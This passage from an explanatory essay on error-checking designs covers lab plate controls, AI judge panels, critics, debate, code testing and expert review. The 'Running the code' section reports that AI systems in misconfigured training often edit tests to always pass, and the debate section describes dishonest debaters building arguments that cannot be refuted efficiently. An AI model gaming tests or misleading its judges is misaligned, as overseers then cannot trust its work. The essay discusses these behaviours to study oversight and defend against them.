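In all three cases the shop receives one bill, so an assistant who only counts the envelopes won't notice anything.

Laboratories put control samples with known results in some of a plate's wells. If a technician starts filling the plate one well too late, the control shifts with the other samples. A laboratory that expects the control in a particular well will find a different sample there. But if its software locates the control by its result and counts the other positions from that well, the plate will seem correct, because the positions relative to the control haven't changed.

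A control in a corner well can show that someone has turned a plate round, because the control will appear in the opposite corner. But as Lynch and colleagues point out, controls in the same position on every plate can't show that someone has used the wrong plate.

A laboratory can also retest the original sample. *Analytical Validation of a Genomic Newborn Screening Workflow* (Hovhannesyan, Helou et al., 2025) describes a Belgian project that screens babies' dried blood spots for genetic diseases. Whenever a result is positive, the laboratory repeats the whole process from the original blood spot. If two babies' samples were swapped, the healthy baby who seemed to have the disease will test negative the second time. But if a technician loses a sick baby's sample and pipettes a healthy baby's twice, the laboratory won't catch the error this way, because both results are negative and it repeats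 only positive ones.

A comparison sample may also contain the error it is supposed to reveal. *A method for detecting and correcting feature misidentification on expression microarrays* describes how to find upside-down plates in the manufacture of gene chips by comparing chips from one print batch with chips from several others. But if someone turns a plate early in the process, the mistake can persist through many batches, and the comparison will miss it if all the compared batches are affected.

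Patients' sex can serve as a known answer without using up any wells. A plate with 8 rows and 12 columns has 172 pairs of neighbouring wells, and a sex check can't detect a swap between two samples of the same sex. Lynch and colleagues compared several ways of arranging them:

| Arrangement of men and women | Neighbour swaps that go unnoticed | Reveals an upside-down plate? |
|---|---|---|
| Chequerboard | 0 | No |
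| Regular pattern that changes when turned round | 36 | Yes |
| Random | About 85 | Almost certainly |

The chequerboard catches every swap between neighbours, but it looks the same upside down, so it can't reveal a rotated plate. Giving each plate its own regular pattern would also reveal when one plate is mistaken for another, but at least 56 swaps would then go unnoticed on most plates. A complicated layout may cause more pipetting mistakes than it catches, so Lynch and colleagues consider a random order a reasonable choice.

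Planted errors can also measure how well a reviewer works. Suppose an accountant hides ten errors in a ledger, and a reviewer finds eight of them along with 12 real ones. If the reviewer finds real errors at the same rate, the ledger has about 15 real errors (12 / 0.8), so about three remain undetected. This estimate depends on the planted errors being as hard to find as the real ones. If the planted errors are all typing mistakes, for example, finding eight of them doesn't show whether the reviewer would notice a misaligned column.

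### Anchors that share the judges' error

Afrin and Shihab's correction for a panel of AI judges uses two anchors, which are estimates of quality from outside the panel. It assumes that the anchors' errors are unrelated to the judges'. That may not be true if, for example, the AI judges and the people who provide the anchor scores both overrate long answers.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, derives a way to measure this overlap. The model is

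judge's score = t + c + e

anchor's score = t + λc + u,

where t is the true quality, c is the error that all the judges share, and e and u are separate random errors. The number λ (lambda) shows how much of the judges' shared error the anchor also contains. It is 0 for a clean anchor and 1 for an anchor that contains all of it.

Let T and C be the variances of t and c. The scores provide four kinds of covariance:

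- between two judges, K = T + C
- between the judges and anchor 1, M₁ = T + λ₁C
- between the judges and anchor 2, M₂ = T + λ₂C
- between the two anchors, P = T + λ₁λ₂C.

Solving these for T gives

T = (KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂).

Suppose that T is 6, C is 4 and each anchor contains half of the judges' shared error. Then K is 10, M₁ and M₂ are both 8, and P is 7. Someone who assumes that anchor 1 is clean will take M₁ as the variance of true quality, because a clean anchor shares only true quality with the judges. They will therefore estimate T as 8 and C as 2. Since M₂ is also 8, anchor 2 will seem clean too. Sunkavalli's formula gives the correct value of T, (70 − 64) / (17 − 16) = 6, which implies that λ is 0.5 for both anchors.

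The same thing happened in simulations where the trusted anchor's error had a correlation of 0.6 with the judges' shared error. The method that assumed this anchor was clean estimated the other anchor's correlation at almost exactly zero, but the true value was 0.5. Sunkavalli's method estimated it at 0.501.

The formula is undefined if an anchor contains all of the judges' shared error, because the denominator becomes zero. If both anchors contain all of it, all four covariances in the example are 10. A panel with no shared error and a true-quality variance of 10 would give the same covariances.

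No real panel has yet met the method's assumptions. One is that true quality and the shared error affect every judge's score equally, so that all pairs of judges have the same covariance. Sunkavalli tested this on three people who had rated 431 stories and on six language models that had graded 499 answers, and both panels failed. When the method was used on the language models despite the failed test, it gave estimates of 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03 for artificial anchors with correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7, although a correlation can't be higher than 1. Rescaling the judges' scores with the answer key brought the estimates down to 0.02, 0.27 and 0.56, but with wide margins of error, and anyone who has the complete answer key doesn't need the estimator.

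If the judges and anchors all use a short scale such as 1 to 5, no number of anchors is enough to identify the correlation. Sunkavalli also advises against using the method when all the judges work from the same prompt template, because the template can give them a further shared error that no statistic from the panel can separate out.

### Critics that name the flaw

A critic looks for faults in an answer before a judge decides whether to accept it. Its main advantage over a score is that it can point to a specific fault, which the judge can check.

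*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this. It collected long solutions to difficult questions, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed ones. Models had to decide whether each solution or sentence was correct and, if it wasn't, name the error. The table shows how often the best model and the human experts named the same error as the notes.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
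|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban, an invented language | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason | 40% | 26% |

The arguments in the last row are particularly hard to criticise because they have no wrong conclusion to raise suspicion. Even the experts often disagreed about what was wrong with them, so some may not have a single clear flaw.

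Giving models the correct solution helped them find errors. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the best model identified the first error in 69% of flawed solutions. OpenAI's o3 identified it in 79% when it was also given the correct solution. The test included models up to o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the latest models would probably score higher. Another model judged whether two descriptions referred to the same error, which adds some uncertainty to all these figures.

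Finding a flaw is useful only if the judge acts on it. The 2025 preprint of *FindTheFlaws* cites a 2022 experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critique. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether critics also help AI judges. A strong model wrote an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In one condition, the strong model also criticized the answer. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles.

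The gains below are on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Author and critic | Judge | Gain from the critic | Checked without a critic | Checked with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
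| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With a critic, the three judges that kept checking the work accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected right ones about as often as before. The other two judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Their critics were also no better than the judges at recognising wrong answers, so the experiment can't show which problem mattered more. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points.

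Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Letting the two sides answer each other made no measurable difference, so a single critique is the better choice because it takes less work. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge will check what the critic writes.

The critic here was the same model as the author, so it had no knowledge that the author lacked. It helped because models are often better at checking an answer than at producing one, and because it gave the judge something to test, such as an input that makes the program fail. An error caused by a false belief would probably get past both the author and the critic.

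### Debate and very long arguments

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of about 100 words. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before reading the debate and again afterward.

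| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People who heard from one model arguing for one side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate significantly improved people's accuracy, but the 57.6% they reached is not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, and most other AI judges gained little. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. In panels of similar judges who discussed their answers, judges in a correct minority gave up their view more often than judges in a wrong minority. The opposite was true in more varied panels.

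Debate is meant to let each side keep narrowing in on the weakest part of the other's argument until the question is simple enough for the judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) explains the main theoretical objection, which is that a dishonest debater may be able to produce an argument that the opponent can't efficiently refute. For example, a calculation might have 1,000 steps, one of which is false, with neither debater able to tell which. The opponent can say there must be a mistake somewhere, but could say the same about a correct calculation. A judge who checks steps at random has to check 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding the false one.

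Theorists have proposed debate rules that make such arguments less useful, but the experiments described here don't test those rules. The debates have three turns of 100 words, which leaves little room to hide a mistake among hundreds of steps. Elasky and colleagues also say the theoretical analysis doesn't directly apply to their format.

Another approach has the models work together to find the exact point on which they disagree. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average and by up to 27.5% in some conditions. Suppose one model says the fence posts cost £480 and another says £520. They agree on the price per post and on the 12 gaps, so they disagree only on whether 12 gaps need 12 posts or 13. The judge can settle that with a sketch. But if both models count gaps instead of posts, they will agree on £480 and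 have nothing to resolve.

### Running the code

Running a program shows what it does, regardless of what its author believes. How well this reveals mistakes depends on where the expected results come from. Suppose a model writes a function that calculates the number of fence posts by dividing the length by the spacing. For a 60-metre fence with posts every 5 metres, it returns 12. If the same model also writes the test, it will probably expect 12, and the test will pass. The test will catch the error if somebody instead counts the posts in a drawing and enters 13 as the expected result.

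Even tests written by people can be wrong or incomplete. While running debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues noticed that some critics' objections pointed to mismatches between a task's description and its tests. They used these to build a corrected version of the benchmark. For their main experiment they chose CodeContests+, which adds new test cases to an older collection so that fewer wrong programs pass and fewer correct ones fail.

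The tests also have to be kept where the system can't edit them. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often edit the tests to always pass instead of solving the problem. Keeping a separate copy of the tests prevents this, much as the surviving raw logs let Liu recompute agents' scores.

Running a program works well in combination with having a critic review it. A judge may not be able to tell whether the critic's general complaint is fair, but anyone can run the program on an input that the critic says will break it.

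### Looking up the source

Looking up a source replaces a model's memory with text that somebody else wrote. Much of the evidence that this helps comes from debates about stories. When the debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't see, the judge reached more accurate verdicts after a debate than after hearing from a single model. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the story too. Elasky and colleagues note that this suggests part of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than arguing about it. Because these experiments measured debate, they give only a rough idea of how much source lookup would achieve by itself.

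A lookup can fail if the source is wrong or copied its figure from the system under test. It can also fail if someone looks up the wrong entry, as with the shifted gene lists from Duke.

A lookup is more useful when it checks a detail that would be different if the entry were wrong. To check a quotation, for example, a reader can compare its exact words with the cited page. Almost any quotation would pass a check that confirmed only that the book exists and includes that page.

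### Asking an expert

Experts know facts that never appear in the material they review, as the postal worker did, and they can notice when something is missing. But a single expert can be a weak check. In the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, one clinician named only 34% of the errors. The clinician scored 0.55 for telling correct answers from flawed ones, while the best model scored 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of correct answers accepted with the share of accepted answers that were correct. Accepting every answer would have scored 0.44.

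This comparison puts the clinician at a disadvantage, because Recchia and colleagues deliberately selected difficult questions and used the views of several clinicians to decide what was wrong with each answer. They think a group would have done better than one person. On the sentences about surgery, three clinicians, judged by their majority view, scored 0.94 and named 85% of the errors, though that was a different task and the 85% came from only 39 flawed sentences.

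Experts with similar training may share misconceptions, so their agreement has the same weakness as agreement between similar models. It therefore makes sense to give experts questions that simpler checks can't answer. For example, a clinician's time is better spent judging whether a treatment suits the patient than checking whether the dose matches the prescription.

### Comparing the designs

The costs in this table are rough comparisons and assume that an outside reference exists.

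| Design | Outside information | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | Relative cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot checks | Facts about a few records | Shifts that affect many records | Rare errors, and shifts between equal neighbours | Low for common errors, high for rare ones | Strong |
| Planted answers | Results that the tester already knows | Shifts that separate a control from its expected result or place | Shifts that happened before someone added the control, or that don't reach it | Low | Strong, but depends on placement |
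| Separate measurements of the same items | Data that went through different hands | Mix-ups in one set of data | Mix-ups that affect both sets together | High, unless the data already exist | Strong in genetics |
| Anchors for AI judges | A separate estimate of quality | The typical size of the judges' shared error | Errors that the anchors share completely | Medium to high | Weak, and mostly from simulations |
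| A single critique | A specific objection that the judge can test | Mistakes that the critic recognises and the judge confirms | False beliefs that the author and critic share | Low to medium | Moderate, with gains in three of five pairings |
| Debate | Arguments and evidence for both answers | Mistakes that one side can point out clearly | Flaws in very long arguments, and errors that both sides share | Medium | Mixed |
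| Running code | The program's actual behaviour | Wrong results on the tested inputs | Untested cases, and tests that expect the wrong result | Low once the tests exist | Strong for what the tests cover |
| Looking up sources | Text that somebody else wrote | False facts and misquotations | Errors in the source, and lookups of the wrong entry | Low to medium | Moderate and partly indirect |
| Expert review | Knowledge of the subject | Missing conditions and implausible claims | Common misconceptions and subtle slips | High | Mixed, and better for groups than for one person |
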